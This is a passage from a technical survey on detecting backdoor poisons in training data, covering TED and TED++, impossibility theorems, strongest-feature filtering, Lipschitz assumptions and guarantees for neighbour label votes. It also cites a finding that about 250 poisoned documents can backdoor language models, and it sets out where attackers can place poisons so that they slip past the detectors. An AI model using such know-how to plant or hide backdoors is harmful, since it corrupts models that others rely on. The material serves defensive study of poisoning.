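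Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TED++*, object that a rank records order but not distance. Even if an input's vector is far from all clean examples, one of them must still be the nearest. If that example belongs to the class the model predicts for the input, the input gets the best possible rank. A latent space with hundreds of dimensions is mostly empty, and distances in such spaces tend to be similar, so tiny differences can decide which example is nearest. The problem gets worse when the clean set is small. Le and colleagues plotted one attack on CIFAR-10 layer by layer and found a stage where most poisoned inputs had left the region of clean data but still had the best rank.

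Their remedy assumes that each class's clean vectors lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the surrounding space. They imagine a tube around this surface and give any input outside it the worst possible rank, which equals the size of the clean set. To estimate the tube's radius at a layer, they take the half of each class's clean examples nearest the input and find the largest distance between any two of them. The radius is the largest such distance across all classes. They treat an input as outside the tube if it is farther than this radius from the nearest clean example with its predicted label.

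(Taken literally, this formula gives a radius of zero when there are only two clean examples per class, since half of two is a single point. Le and colleagues also describe a slightly different radius that avoids the problem, and they do report results for that case.)

TED++ thus uses the distances that TED discarded. Much like SLOF, it compares an input's distance from its neighbours with the distances between those neighbours. The table gives average AUROCs over nine attacks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic sign images.

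| Clean examples per class | CIFAR-10: TED | CIFAR-10: TED++ | GTSRB: TED | GTSRB: TED++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

The tube helps most when clean examples are scarce, which is consistent with the objection, but it doesn't help against every attack. With five clean examples per class on CIFAR-10, TED had an AUROC of 0.99 against an overlaid-picture trigger, compared with 0.92 for TED++. On Tiny ImageNet, another detector, which changes the network's activations and checks whether its predictions stay the same, beat TED++ on three of four attacks. TED++ had the higher average, 0.89 compared with 0.82, because the other detector did badly on the fourth attack.

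Le and colleagues maintain that a poisoned input's path through a network inherently differs from a clean one's. Results on nine attacks support this, but nobody has proved it, and an attacker can try to make the paths more alike. *TED-LaST* (2025), a follow-up to the original TED test, reports that adaptive attacks can do this.

### A worked example

Suppose the latent space is a line, with ten clean frogs at 0, 1, 2, ..., 9 and ten clean airplanes at 20, 21, 22, ..., 29. The suspect data contain these twenty examples and seven more that are all labelled "frog". The seven are an ordinary frog at 4.4, an isolated example at 13.4, a mislabelled airplane at 22.4, and four poisons clumped together at 24.3, 24.4, 24.5 and 24.6. The table uses k = 3 and, of the four poisons, scores the one at 24.4. Bold marks a flagged example. For TED and TED++, the table shows the rank at one layer, using the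 given label in place of the network's prediction.

| Score | Reference set | Flag if | Ordinary | Isolated | Clumped | Mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours with another label | Suspect data | 2 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | **3** |
| Third neighbour distance | Suspect data | above 3 | 1.4 | **6.4** | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Third neighbour distance | Clean frogs | above 3 | 1.4 | **6.4** | **17.4** | **15.4** |
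| Average distance to three neighbours | Suspect data | below 0.3 | 0.8 | 5.4 | **0.13** | 0.8 |
| SLOF | Suspect data | above 2 | 1.3 | **2.8** | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| TED rank | All clean examples | above 5 | 1 | 1 | **11** | **11** |
| TED++ rank (tube radius 4) | All clean examples | above 5 | 1 | **20** | **20** | **20** |

The distance to the third neighbour appears twice, and changing only the reference set raises the number of bad examples it catches from one to all three. Clean data with reliable labels matter more here than the choice of formula. TED has the weakness that Le and colleagues describe. It gives the isolated example the best possible rank only because the nearest frog is slightly closer than the nearest airplane.

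An attacker can cause false alarms as well as misses with SLOF, though the table leaves out the false alarms. The clump makes its clean neighbours look sparse by comparison, so the airplanes at 24, 25 and 26 also score above 2. The one at 25 scores 2.7, almost as much as the isolated example.

The two tests that catch everything also depend on the gap between the classes. If frogs and airplanes were mixed together on the line, the mislabelled airplane would have clean frogs beside it, and both tests would miss it.

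## Can poisons be detected without assumptions about the data?

Every test described so far depends on some regularity in the data, such as the gap between frogs and airplanes in the worked example. No test can catch every poison in every dataset without assuming some regularity, and the reasons why help to show what a guarantee has to assume.

### Detection as a guessing game

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, define backdoor detection as a guessing game. A fair coin flip determines how a training set of N examples is drawn. On heads, every example comes from the clean distribution P₀. On tails, each example has a probability γ of coming from P_b, a distribution chosen by the attacker, and otherwise comes from P₀. The detector must guess how the coin landed. Its risk is its probability of guessing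 wrong, so guessing at random has a risk of ½. A guarantee of α means that the risk is at most α for every allowed pair of P₀ and P_b.

The rules must require the two distributions to differ, since nobody could detect poisons that follow the clean distribution exactly. Pichler and colleagues require a total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities that P₀ and P_b give to the same event) of at least 1 − β. With β = 0.001, some set of examples must contain at least 99.9% of poisons and at most 0.1% of clean data. A detector given both distributions could then recognise a fully poisoned dataset from a single example, with a risk of 0.05%.

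A real defender doesn't know P_b. Pichler and colleagues proved that if there are infinitely many possible examples and β is above zero, every detector built without that knowledge has a worst-case risk of ½, even if P₀ is known exactly. For any such detector, some clean distribution and some attack make it no better than random guessing. A detector built from only a sample of clean data can't do better, and a similar limit applies to judging one suspect example at a time.

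### The proof on a small example

Suppose each training example is a whole number from 1 to 1,000,000, and in clean data every number is equally likely. The attacker secretly picks 1,000 of these numbers at random and draws every poison from those 1,000. To make detection as easy as possible, suppose the attacker poisons either the whole dataset or none of it.

A defender who had the attacker's list would need only one poisoned example to detect the attack. Without the list, each poison looks like any other random number, because the attacker chose the list at random. Only a repeated number can reveal the attack, because poisoned and clean datasets have exactly the same distribution as long as no number appears twice.

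A poisoned dataset of 10 examples contains a repeat only 4.4% of the time, so no detector can have an average risk below 0.478 across all possible lists. With 38 examples, a repeat is slightly more likely than not, and the lowest possible average risk is about 0.25. If the numbers run up to a trillion and the secret list contains a billion, the defender needs about 37,000 examples to get the risk that low. If there are infinitely many possible examples, the attacker can make the list so long that repeats almost never occur in a dataset of any fixed size.

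In general, if there are V possible examples and the secret list contains S = βV of them, the theorem gives

risk ≥ ½ exp(−N² / (S − N)), for N below S.

The number of examples the defender needs therefore grows roughly as the square root of βV. For a risk of 10% with β = 0.001, the defender needs about 60 examples for Iris, a small table of flower measurements with about two million possible rows, and more than 10³⁶⁹⁷ for CIFAR-10.

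That number is less alarming than it looks because V counts every possible arrangement of coloured pixels, nearly all of which look like static, and the proof treats them all as equally likely clean pictures. If each example includes its label, the labels are random too, so there is no pattern for a classifier to learn or for poisons to corrupt. The theorem rules out a detector that works for every clean distribution and every attack, but not one that works for photographs. Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that detectors have succeeded in specific settings.

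They also constructed an attack that does harm, against a detector that checks the data along one fixed direction. The attacker knows the direction, flips the labels of some points, and moves those points so that the distribution along it stays the same. With about half of 150 points poisoned, the detector found nothing unusual, even though the poisons had moved the classifier's boundary. But a second check in the perpendicular direction would have found the poisons easily, because they are about seven standard deviations out of place there. The example shows the danger of a fixed test that the attacker knows about, more than a general difficulty in detecting poisons.

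*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) narrows the range of attacks that matter. It considers backdoors whose trigger is a secret rule that the model must learn from poisoned labels. A training procedure that installs such a rule has, in effect, learned it from examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples of the same kind could recover the rule by running the same procedure.

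Kaneko tested this on four language models, using sequences of 16 numbers. When the secret rule depended on a single position, the attacker's models applied it to new sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using random weights, both the attacker's and the defender's models fitted most of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. An attacker therefore can't expect a trigger rule as patternless as the secret list above to work on new inputs. This doesn't provide a detector, because the defender first needs labelled examples of the trigger. It also doesn't cover attacks like the one on the dog and fish classifier, which only have to work on one picture.

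### When detection becomes possible

Detection is possible when there are few enough possible examples. Pichler and colleagues give a detector that compares how often each value occurs with its probability under P₀, and raises an alarm if the total variation distance is at least γ(1 − β)/2. Its risk is at most α whenever

α > 2V exp(−2Nγ²(1 − β)² / V²).

With ten possible values, 10% poison, β = 0.001 and a target risk of 10%, this requires about 26,500 examples. The requirement grows roughly as V², which is much faster than necessary. *Hypothesis Testing For Densities and High-Dimensional Multinomials* (Balakrishnan and Wasserman, 2017) analyses a test whose requirement grows only as the square root of V, and *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* (2016) gives the same rate for counting repeats when P₀ is uniform. A tenfold drop in the poison rate γ still requires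 about a hundred times as many examples.

Statisticians knew of this kind of impossibility long before anyone applied it to backdoors. Balakrishnan and Wasserman note that no test can reliably tell an arbitrary known distribution from all those a fixed distance away. They study two restrictions, either of which makes the problem solvable: a finite number of categories or a Lipschitz density.

In practice a defender usually has a sample of clean data but doesn't know P₀. Pichler and colleagues relate this case to out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs that come from a different distribution from the training data. Treating each whole dataset as one input, they prove that a defender with enough clean examples is guaranteed to do almost as well as one who knows both P₀ and P_b if and only if out-of-distribution detection is learnable for the distributions in question.

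*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) gives several conditions under which OOD detection is learnable. Separation between the clean and outlier regions isn't enough, because a finite clean sample is consistent with infinitely many boundaries between them. A detector that allowed for every such boundary would have to flag too much clean data.

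Outliers can be detected if a gap of known width τ separates their region from that of the clean data. No outlier can then lie within τ of a clean example, so the defender can flag everything farther than τ from its nearest clean neighbour. This is the k-th neighbour distance test with k = 1 and a clean reference set. The test catches every outlier, and its false alarm rate falls towards zero as the reference set grows. If the clean data also lie in a region of known maximum width, the defender can calculate in advance how many clean examples are enough. Garov and Chaudhuri obtain similar results without a gap if the regions don't overlap and one of the two densities meets a Hölder condition, a generalisation of the Lipschitz condition.

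So a neighbour test can have a guarantee, but only if the attacker's poisons satisfy the gap condition. The mislabelled airplane in the worked example doesn't, so the defender would again have to compare it only with clean frogs, and every poison labelled "frog" would have to lie more than τ from every clean frog.

### Hats, tennis balls and antlers

The difficulty remains even if we consider only realistic pictures. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that without assumptions about the structure of the data, it is impossible to distinguish a backdoor trigger from an ordinary feature. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without changing the labels. Adding a hat to a picture from another class then made the trained model more likely to classify it as a cat. But a collection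 might also contain cats in hats because people enjoy photographing them. If the same pictures could have come from an attacker or from cat owners, a detector given only the pictures must produce the same result in both cases.

Some backdoors arise without an attacker. Khaddaj and colleagues could make a model trained on the unaltered ImageNet answer "tennis ball" by adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else. They cite earlier work in which deer antlers had a similar effect on CIFAR-10 models. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports natural counterparts of most kinds of planted backdoor in models trained on clean data. The birthday cake pictures in CC3M are another example.

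The argument rules out a detector meant to identify who put a pattern in the data. A defender could still pursue the weaker goal of removing any pattern that works like a backdoor, whoever put it there. For example, deleting the surplus cake pictures is a good idea whoever added them. Khaddaj and colleagues take roughly this approach. They assume that the planted feature is the strongest one in the dataset, reasoning that any stronger feature would make a better backdoor.

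To define strength, they train many models on random subsets of the data. A feature is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as containing a red square. Let g(j) be the average margin on examples with the feature when the training subset contains exactly j other examples with it. (The margin is the model's score for the given label minus its highest score for any other label.) The feature's strength is then

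s(j) = g(j + 1) − g(j),

the benefit of one more such example. If there are p poisons and each subset contains half of the data, the assumption is that the trigger's strength at j = p/2 exceeds that of every other feature shared by exactly p examples, by at least some δ > 0.

A successful backdoor must be strong at some number of poisons, because g has to rise from a low value with no poisons to a high one with all p. But g may stop rising before p/2. In one of eight experiments on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the data poisoned, half of the poisons were enough for the backdoor to work fully, so adding one more made no difference. Estimated strength separated poisons from clean pictures with an AUROC of only 0.61. Using subsets of 30% instead of 50% raised this to 0.99. The researchers could diagnose the problem because they knew which pictures were poisoned, which a defender wouldn't know.

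If the assumption holds, a theorem guarantees detection when datamodels are accurate enough. Datamodels predict a model's margin on an example by adding up a weight for each example in its training subset. Suppose their mean squared error is at most ε and p of the n training examples are poisons. If δ > 2pC√ε n^(1/4), where C is a constant, the p examples with the highest estimated strength are exactly the poisons. However, the theorem gives no value for C, and the defender doesn't know p.

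It also requires a lot of computation. Each experiment involved training 100,000 models, which took 16 graphics processors about a day even with a small network and small pictures. Finding the strongest set exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and a commercial solver took several days on a simplified version. The researchers instead used an approximate search, which the guarantee doesn't cover. They then deleted the 10% of pictures with the highest scores (20% in the difficult experiment). When the poison rate was 1.5%, at least 4,250 of the 5,000 deleted pictures were clean.

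The approximate version still cut attack success rates from between 16% and 99% to between 0.8% and 3.6%, and it lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. An older filter by Jin and colleagues, which assumes that poisons don't help a model classify clean examples, did slightly better in six of the eight experiments and lowered accuracy by less than one point. In the other two, which both used clean-label poisons, attacks still succeeded 10% and 26% of the time.

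### Guarantees for a stated class

Limits on the attacker can also make detection possible. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which the attacker picks a function from a known class and then receives a random trigger. The attacker must replace the function with another from the class that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender sees either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could start from either function and replace it with the other, so the defender could not tell which was the original.

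With a random trigger, the best possible defender fails with a probability proportional to ε times the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible combination. The defender predicts the function's output on the suspect input from its outputs on other inputs, repeats this with fresh samples, and raises an alarm if most predictions disagree with the actual output. This resembles the label vote, with a more general predictor in place of the neighbours, but it may take too long to compute. Christiano and colleagues show that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender exists for the class of all reasonably small circuits. Their game also concerns inputs to a finished model, so it gives no direct guarantee for filtering training data.

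More recent work remains within these limits. *RPP* (2026) certifies the detection of poisoned samples under stated conditions on the trigger and the target class. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) tests its detector against an attack designed to evade it, but concedes that the set of such attacks is open-ended and that a better one may exist.

### What a useful assumption must do

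An assumption used to detect poisons has to hold for clean data, or the test will raise false alarms. The poisons of interest have to violate it, because the test can't distinguish them from clean data if they fit the assumption equally well. The defender also has to be able to check the assumption, preferably on data the attacker hasn't touched.

The strongest-feature assumption has trouble with the first and last of these. Clean data has strong features too, and Khaddaj and colleagues mention rare dog breeds, where each extra picture helps the model a lot. Their filter would delete 10% of an unpoisoned dataset, and it cannot show that the data was clean. The gap of width τ is hard to check because it depends on where future attackers will put their poisons. A Lipschitz limit on label probabilities concerns only clean data, but an attacker can still choose poisons whose labels are plausible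 where they lie.

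## What would a Lipschitz assumption guarantee?

Esfandiari and colleagues suggested a Lipschitz assumption but did not specify which function it should apply to. It could apply to at least four: the label probability, the density of the data, the representation map or the trained classifier. Each would help to prove something different, and only the label probability bears directly on a vote among neighbours.

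### Four functions that could be Lipschitz

With two labels, 0 and 1, the label probability η(u) is the chance that a clean example at point u of the latent space has label 1. If η changes by at most L per unit of distance, the labels of nearby clean examples give information about one another. *Shoring Up the Foundations* (2022), which combines a pretrained network's vectors with rough labelling rules, makes this assumption about the network's latent space. It uses how often neighbouring examples have different labels to estimate how much η varies. This estimate errs on the high side, because neighbours have different labels half the time when η is ½ everywhere, even though η doesn't vary at all.

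The density p(u) measures how crowded the clean data are around u. If p is Lipschitz, an example in a crowded region has neighbours in similarly crowded regions, so its k-th neighbour distance should be close to theirs. This would help limit false alarms from relative density tests such as SLOF. It helps much less where data are sparse, because those tests depend on the ratio of two densities and a Lipschitz assumption limits only their difference. Densities of 0.01 and 0.001 differ by only 0.009, but one is ten times the other. Assuming that the density is smooth also provides no information about the labels.

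The representation map φ is Lipschitz with constant M if ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ M‖x − x′‖ for any two inputs. This bound would restrict clean-label attacks that make small changes to a picture. If M = 5 and the attacker may change a picture of a dog by at most 0.5, the picture's vector moves by at most 2.5 and cannot reach the vector of a fish 10 away. But the attacker could start from a different dog picture whose vector is already near the fish's. The bound also doesn't keep the vectors of unlike pictures apart, since a map that sends every picture to the same point is Lipschitz with M = 0.

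If the trained classifier is Lipschitz, a small change to an input can't change its score much. This helps to prove that its answers are stable, but not that the training labels were clean. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) includes a short argument that shows why. A d-dimensional ball of radius 1 can hold n training points that are at least n^(−1/d) apart. A function can then match any labels between −1 and 1 at those points with a Lipschitz constant of at most 2n^(1/d). For 50,000 points in 10 dimensions, this bound is about 5.9, whether the labels are true, flipped or random.

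### Labels without noise

In many datasets, an example almost completely determines its label, because a clear photograph of a frog is always a frog. η is then 0 or 1 at every clean example. Since η changes by 1 between a frog and an airplane, the Lipschitz condition requires the two to be at least 1/L apart. If the clean data fill a connected region, η can't change within it, and every example must have the same label.

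Urner, Ben-David and Shalev-Shwartz (2011), in *Access to Unlabeled Data can Speed up Prediction Time*, found this too strict and proposed a relaxation called probabilistic Lipschitzness. It allows differently labelled examples to be close together as long as this is rare. For every distance λ, it requires that

Pr(a clean example has a point with the other label within λ) ≤ ψ(λ),

where ψ is a function that rises with λ. Suppose the data lie evenly along a line from 0 to 1 and the label changes at ½. No constant L works, but only examples within λ of the midpoint have the other label nearby, so ψ(λ) = 2λ. At λ = 0.01, 98% of the data have uniform surroundings. The share shrinks faster if the data thin out towards the boundary. Urner and colleagues give an example where it falls roughly as e^(−1/λ), so reducing λ from 0.1 to 0.05 divides it by about 22,000.

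*A Novel Data-Dependent Learning Paradigm for Large Hypothesis Classes* (2025) extends the idea to noisy labels by measuring the share of clean data that breaks the Lipschitz limit for a given L. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) applies the same idea to a trained prediction function instead of to the data.

The relaxation is much less useful against an attacker than in ordinary learning. A random clean example falls into the exceptional region with probability at most ψ(λ), which helps to limit false alarms. But an attacker can choose to put all the poisons in the exceptional 2%. A defender could respond by flagging every example whose neighbours are closely divided, but would lose most of the clean data there. A guarantee about missed poisons therefore needs the strict condition, at least wherever the guarantee is supposed to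 apply.

### What the vote can promise

The following derivation is elementary and made here from standard steps. (A theorem by Bahri, Jiang and Gupta (2020), in *Deep k-NN for Noisy Labels*, rests on similar premises.)

Suppose a poison lies at a point u where η(u) = ½ + Δ, and the attacker has given it label 0. Label 1 is the Bayes-optimal label there, meaning the more probable one in clean data, and Δ is the margin. Suppose also that all k of the poison's nearest neighbours lie within a distance

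r = Δ/(2L).

η can change by at most Lr = Δ/2 between u and any of these neighbours. Each clean neighbour therefore has label 1 with probability at least ½ + Δ/2. If Δ = 0.4, η is 0.9 at the poison and at least 0.7 at every neighbour.

Up to m of the neighbours may be other poisons, and in the worst case they all vote for label 0. That leaves at least k − m clean neighbours, which on average cast at least (k − m)(½ + Δ/2) votes for label 1. This is more than half of all k votes whenever

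m < kΔ/(1 + Δ).

The correct label can still lose by bad luck. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a sum of independent votes falls far below its average, and Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2014), in *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification*, use it on neighbours' labels in much the same way. Here it gives

probability of a miss ≤ exp(−(kΔ − m(1 + Δ))² / (2(k − m))).

The table shows the result for Δ = 0.4.

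| Neighbours k | Poisons among them m | Average votes for the correct label, at least | Miss probability, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 63 | 2.3% |
| 200 | 10 | 133 | 0.001% |
| 100 | 20 | 56 | 41% |
| 200 | 20 | 126 | 0.05% |
| 100 | 29 | 49.7 | no guarantee |

Doubling k with the same ten poisons reduces the bound by a factor of more than 2,000. At k = 100, the bound is weak with 20 poisons, and with 29 the correct label no longer wins even on average. Hoeffding's inequality also gives a loose bound. If every clean neighbour in the first row votes correctly with probability exactly 0.7, the true chance of a miss is 0.26%, about a ninth of the bound.

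With more than two labels, the same argument works at any point where one label has probability at least ½ + Δ. That label wins an outright majority, so a poison with any other label loses the vote.

Noiseless labels should give the earlier rule that k must exceed 2m, but substituting Δ = ½ into the formula gives only m < k/3. The formula allows for η dropping from 1 to ¾ among the neighbours, but with noiseless labels η is always 0 or 1. A change from 1 to 0 takes a distance of at least 1/L, which is four times the radius r. Every clean neighbour therefore votes correctly, and the correct label wins whenever k − m > m, which is the earlier rule. The vote is not random in this case, so the miss probability is zero.

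### How many examples it takes

The guarantee needs k neighbours within r, and smoothness alone doesn't ensure this. The usual extra assumption is a lower limit on the density of clean data, so that no part of the region they occupy is nearly empty. The volume of a ball of radius r in D dimensions is proportional to r^D, so halving r multiplies the number of examples needed by 2^D, or 1,024 when D = 10.

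Suppose, for example, that the clean data fill a D-dimensional ball of radius 1 evenly, with L = 1 and Δ = 0.4, so that r = 0.2. Near the centre, a ball of radius 0.2 contains a fraction 0.2^D of the data. With 200/0.2^D examples, we would expect 200 neighbours in that ball, which is enough to find at least 100 almost every time.

| Intrinsic dimension D | Examples needed for L = 1 (r = 0.2) | Examples needed for L = 2 (r = 0.1) |
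|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| 5 | 625,000 | 20 million |
| 10 | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| 20 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2 × 10²² |

CIFAR-10's 50,000 images would be enough in two dimensions but far too few in ten. *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (2021) proves a bound of this type and notes that applying it naively gives very slow convergence in high dimensions.

Some of this data requirement comes from the choice of r. Using half the margin for distance keeps the algebra simple, but a wider radius requires less data in high dimensions. If r = 3Δ/(4L), each clean neighbour votes correctly with probability at least 0.6 when Δ = 0.4. Matching the 2.3% bound with ten poisons then takes 290 neighbours instead of 100, but the larger ball holds 58 times as much data when D = 10. The requirement falls from 2 billion to 98 million, which is still far beyond most labelled datasets.

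The dimension that matters here is the intrinsic one. A latent space may have 2,048 coordinates while the data in it vary in far fewer directions. Jiang (2017), in *Non-Asymptotic Uniform Rates of Consistency for k-NN Regression*, proved that if the data lie on a smooth curved surface, the distance to the k-th neighbour shrinks at a rate set by the surface's dimension. The defender doesn't have to know the surface or change the method. (How many dimensions real representations have is a matter for measurement.)

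Chaudhuri and Dasgupta argue for measuring smoothness by share of the data instead of by distance. An example's k nearest neighbours lie in a ball that contains about k/n of the n clean examples, however wide the ball is, so a vote depends on how much η changes across a ball holding that share. Their definition lets η change between two points by at most a constant times μ^α, where μ is the share of the data in the ball centred on one point and reaching the other. This suits a latent space where some classes are tightly packed and others are spread out, and it needs no lower limit on density. But α can still depend on the dimension D. Under the usual assumptions, a Lipschitz η gives α = 1/D, so with D = 10, halving the change in η still takes 1,024 times as many examples.

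### Adding a distance test

A defender can measure the distances to an example's neighbours rather than assume they are small. This suggests a combined test that flags an example if the distance to its k-th neighbour exceeds r₀ = Δ/(2L), or if it loses the label vote.

Suppose first that a poison lies farther than r₀ from every clean example. If k is greater than m, the poison's k nearest neighbours can't all be poisons, so at least one is clean and more than r₀ away. The distance to the k-th neighbour is then also more than r₀, and the test flags the poison whatever its label. If k is no greater than m, poisons in a tight clump can have only each other as nearest neighbours and pass both parts of the test.

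If all k neighbours lie within r₀, the vote guarantee applies to any poison with the wrong label and a margin of at least Δ. Together, the two parts cover such poisons in both crowded and empty regions, without any assumption about density. Sparse data now cause false alarms instead of misses, because the test flags every clean example whose neighbours are too far away. In the ten-dimensional example above, the test would flag nearly all of the 50,000 clean examples, which the defender would notice.

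The defender has no such warning about L. If the true constant is twice the assumed one, η can fall to ½ within r₀, and the clean neighbours' votes may be no better than coin tosses. *Computationally lightweight classifiers with frequentist bounds on predictions* (2026) likewise assumes a Lipschitz label probability with a known L. An estimate from the data could be used instead only if it held at the places an attacker might choose, and an average over the dataset is weak evidence that it does.

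### What passes both tests

A poisoned example passes the nearest-neighbour check if its neighbours are close and most of them share its label. Such an example isn't suspicious under η, because a clean example at the same point would probably have the same label. Neither a smaller L nor a larger dataset helps to detect it.

Clean-label backdoors can fit this description. If φ barely responds to a small patch, a picture of a dog with the patch and the label "dog" lies among ordinary dogs, but a network trained on enough such pictures may learn to associate the patch with dogs. The single poison in Shafahi and colleagues' full retraining experiments drifted back among its own class, so it would pass too, though it did little harm. The near-identical birthday cakes in CC3M are more worrying. They created a working backdoor, but if they had carried a class label instead of a caption, their neighbours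 would have been extremely close and all had the same label.

The guarantee also doesn't cover regions where the margin is below Δ. An attacker whose target is an ambiguous picture that could be a dog or a fish may need to place poisons only in such a region. The defender can choose a smaller Δ, but then needs many more examples. At Δ = 0.1 with ten poisons, reaching the 2.3% bound takes 950 neighbours, and r₀ shrinks to a quarter of its value at Δ = 0.4. With D = 10, filling the smaller ball with that many neighbours takes about 10 million times as many examples as at Δ = 0.4. At a margin of exactly zero, no number of examples is enough, because clean labels there are equally likely to be either class and neither label is wrong.

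### How the representation can spoil the vote

Hoeffding's inequality requires independent votes. The clean votes are independent if φ was fixed without using their labels, because distance alone then determines which examples are neighbours. If the defender trains φ on the labels later used as votes, those labels affect which examples become neighbours. In the extreme case, a network memorises its training labels and groups every example, clean or poisoned, with others of the same label, so every poisoned example wins its vote.

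Dey and Islam saw a less extreme version of this when they used a network trained on the poisoned labels, and their neighbour score did little better than guessing. The independence premise holds for a network trained on separate, trusted data, and for one trained without labels if the attacker had no influence on its training. In both cases, we must still assume that η is smooth in the resulting latent space.

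### How many poisons k must allow for

The derivation needs an upper limit on m. The total number of poisons provides one, but the defender has to know or guess it.

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for an attack, whatever the size of the language model. Their main experiment covered 72 models: 24 combinations of model size, clean text and poison count, with three training runs each. The number of poisons also mattered much more than their share of the data when they fine-tuned finished models to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The finding is therefore well supported in the range they tested, but the number needed is only nearly constant, since it rose when many poisons were packed into each training batch.

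If an attack uses a fixed number of poisons, a single value of k can be large enough for clean neighbours to outvote them in a dataset of any size, and the k neighbours get closer together as clean data are added. If the attack used a fixed percentage instead, k would have to grow in proportion to the dataset, and the neighbourhood would never shrink.

With 250 poisons, m is at most 249. At Δ = 0.4 the correct label wins on average once k reaches 872, and k = 1,100 brings the miss bound down to 0.7%. But 250 is a number that was enough for an attack, and nothing prevents an attacker who expects the test from planting 2,000. (Those documents also had no class labels, so a label vote would need some substitute for them.)

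### An attacker who has seen the data

The 2.3% bound applies to a position chosen before the clean labels are randomly drawn, but an attacker who can download the dataset can choose a position afterwards. Suppose the dataset contains 1,000 separate neighbourhoods like the one in the first row of the table, where the true chance of a miss was 0.26%. In two or three of them, enough clean examples will happen to have the less probable label for ten more poisons to swing the vote, and the attacker needs to find only one of these neighbourhoods.

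A guarantee against such an attacker must hold at every position at once. This is possible because there are only finitely many possible sets of neighbours, even though there may be infinitely many positions. Moving a point slightly usually leaves its k nearest neighbours unchanged. Jiang bounds the number of different sets at D × n^D for n examples in D dimensions, then divides the allowed failure probability among them. With n = 50,000, D = 10, Δ = 0.4 and m = 10, limiting the chance that the vote fails anywhere to 1% requires k to be about 1,500, whereas 112 is enough for a single fixed position.

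Jiang's count of regions may be too low. The proof divides the space with a plane halfway between each pair of examples, which makes n(n − 1)/2 planes, but counts the regions as if there were only n planes. Counting all the planes raises the required k to about 2,600, so the method still works, but with a larger constant.

The published theorem requires far more than either figure. Its minimum k is 2⁸ × D × ln²(4/δ) × ln n, where δ is the allowed failure probability. For D = 10, δ = 0.05 and n = 50,000, that is about 530,000 neighbours, about ten times the number of examples. Jiang points out that n has to be large enough for a suitable k to exist.

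In the curved-surface version, the distance to the neighbours depends on the surface's dimension, but the number of possible neighbour sets still depends on the dimension of the whole latent space. If an attacker could reach any point in 2,048 dimensions, the direct calculation would require a k of about 277,000. A useful bound would have to restrict the points an attacker can reach, perhaps to those near the clean data. Noiseless labels avoid the problem because every clean neighbour within r₀ votes correctly, which leaves no unlucky neighbourhoods for the attacker to find.

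### The clean examples it would flag

Like Wilson's rule, the vote also flags clean examples whose label isn't Bayes-optimal. Where η = 0.9, one clean example in ten has such a label, and the better the vote works, the more reliably it flags them.

A clean example with the Bayes-optimal label is much safer. If its margin is at least Δ and its neighbours are close, the earlier calculation applies to it too, with m now covering the poisons around clean examples. Adding up the ways in which a clean example can fail gives

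false alarm rate ≤ a + b + c + (miss bound),

where a is the share of clean examples whose label isn't Bayes-optimal, b is the share at points with a margin below Δ, and c is the share whose k-th neighbour is farther away than r₀. A density assumption helps to limit c, and probabilistic Lipschitzness can limit the share of clean data near a noiseless boundary. The Lipschitz constant has no effect on a, which is the lowest error rate that any classifier using φ could reach.

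Suppose a dataset has 50,000 clean examples, of which 40,000 lie where the more probable label has a probability of 0.99 and 10,000 where it has a probability of 0.9. Every margin is at least 0.4. Even if all the neighbours are close, the test should flag about 400 examples from the larger group and 1,000 from the smaller, or 2.8% of the clean data. If there are 50 poisons, the test discards 28 clean examples for each poison. More data would make the votes more reliable but would not reduce the number of clean examples discarded.

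The defender could guarantee a false alarm rate as low as the 0.6% in Peri and colleagues' first experiment only if the more probable label had an average probability of at least 99.4%. Their second experiment, which lost 4.3%, comes closer to the derivation's requirements because the pictures that trained φ took no part in the vote. The small classes probably added to its losses, though. A strong guarantee on both rates therefore requires labels that φ almost completely determines, and for such labels the Lipschitz condition amounts to a gap of at least 1/L between the classes.

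## What has been proved about filtering wrong labels by their neighbours?

Most theorems about neighbour votes on mislabelled data assume that the wrong labels arise by chance. Bahri and colleagues let the wrong labels fall anywhere, so their theorems are the closest existing thing to a guarantee against poisoning. Their filter is essentially the label vote test applied to vectors from a preliminary network. The theorems cover only the vote, in a fixed space with two labels.

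### The theorem

The data consist of n clean examples, drawn independently from one distribution, and a set C of corrupted examples in arbitrary positions. The region that the clean data occupy must not be too thin anywhere: a small ball centred on any of its points must have at least a fixed fraction ω of its volume inside the region. The density of clean data must be at least some p₀ > 0 throughout. And η must be Hölder continuous, which means that for some constant H and some exponent α above 0 and at most 1,

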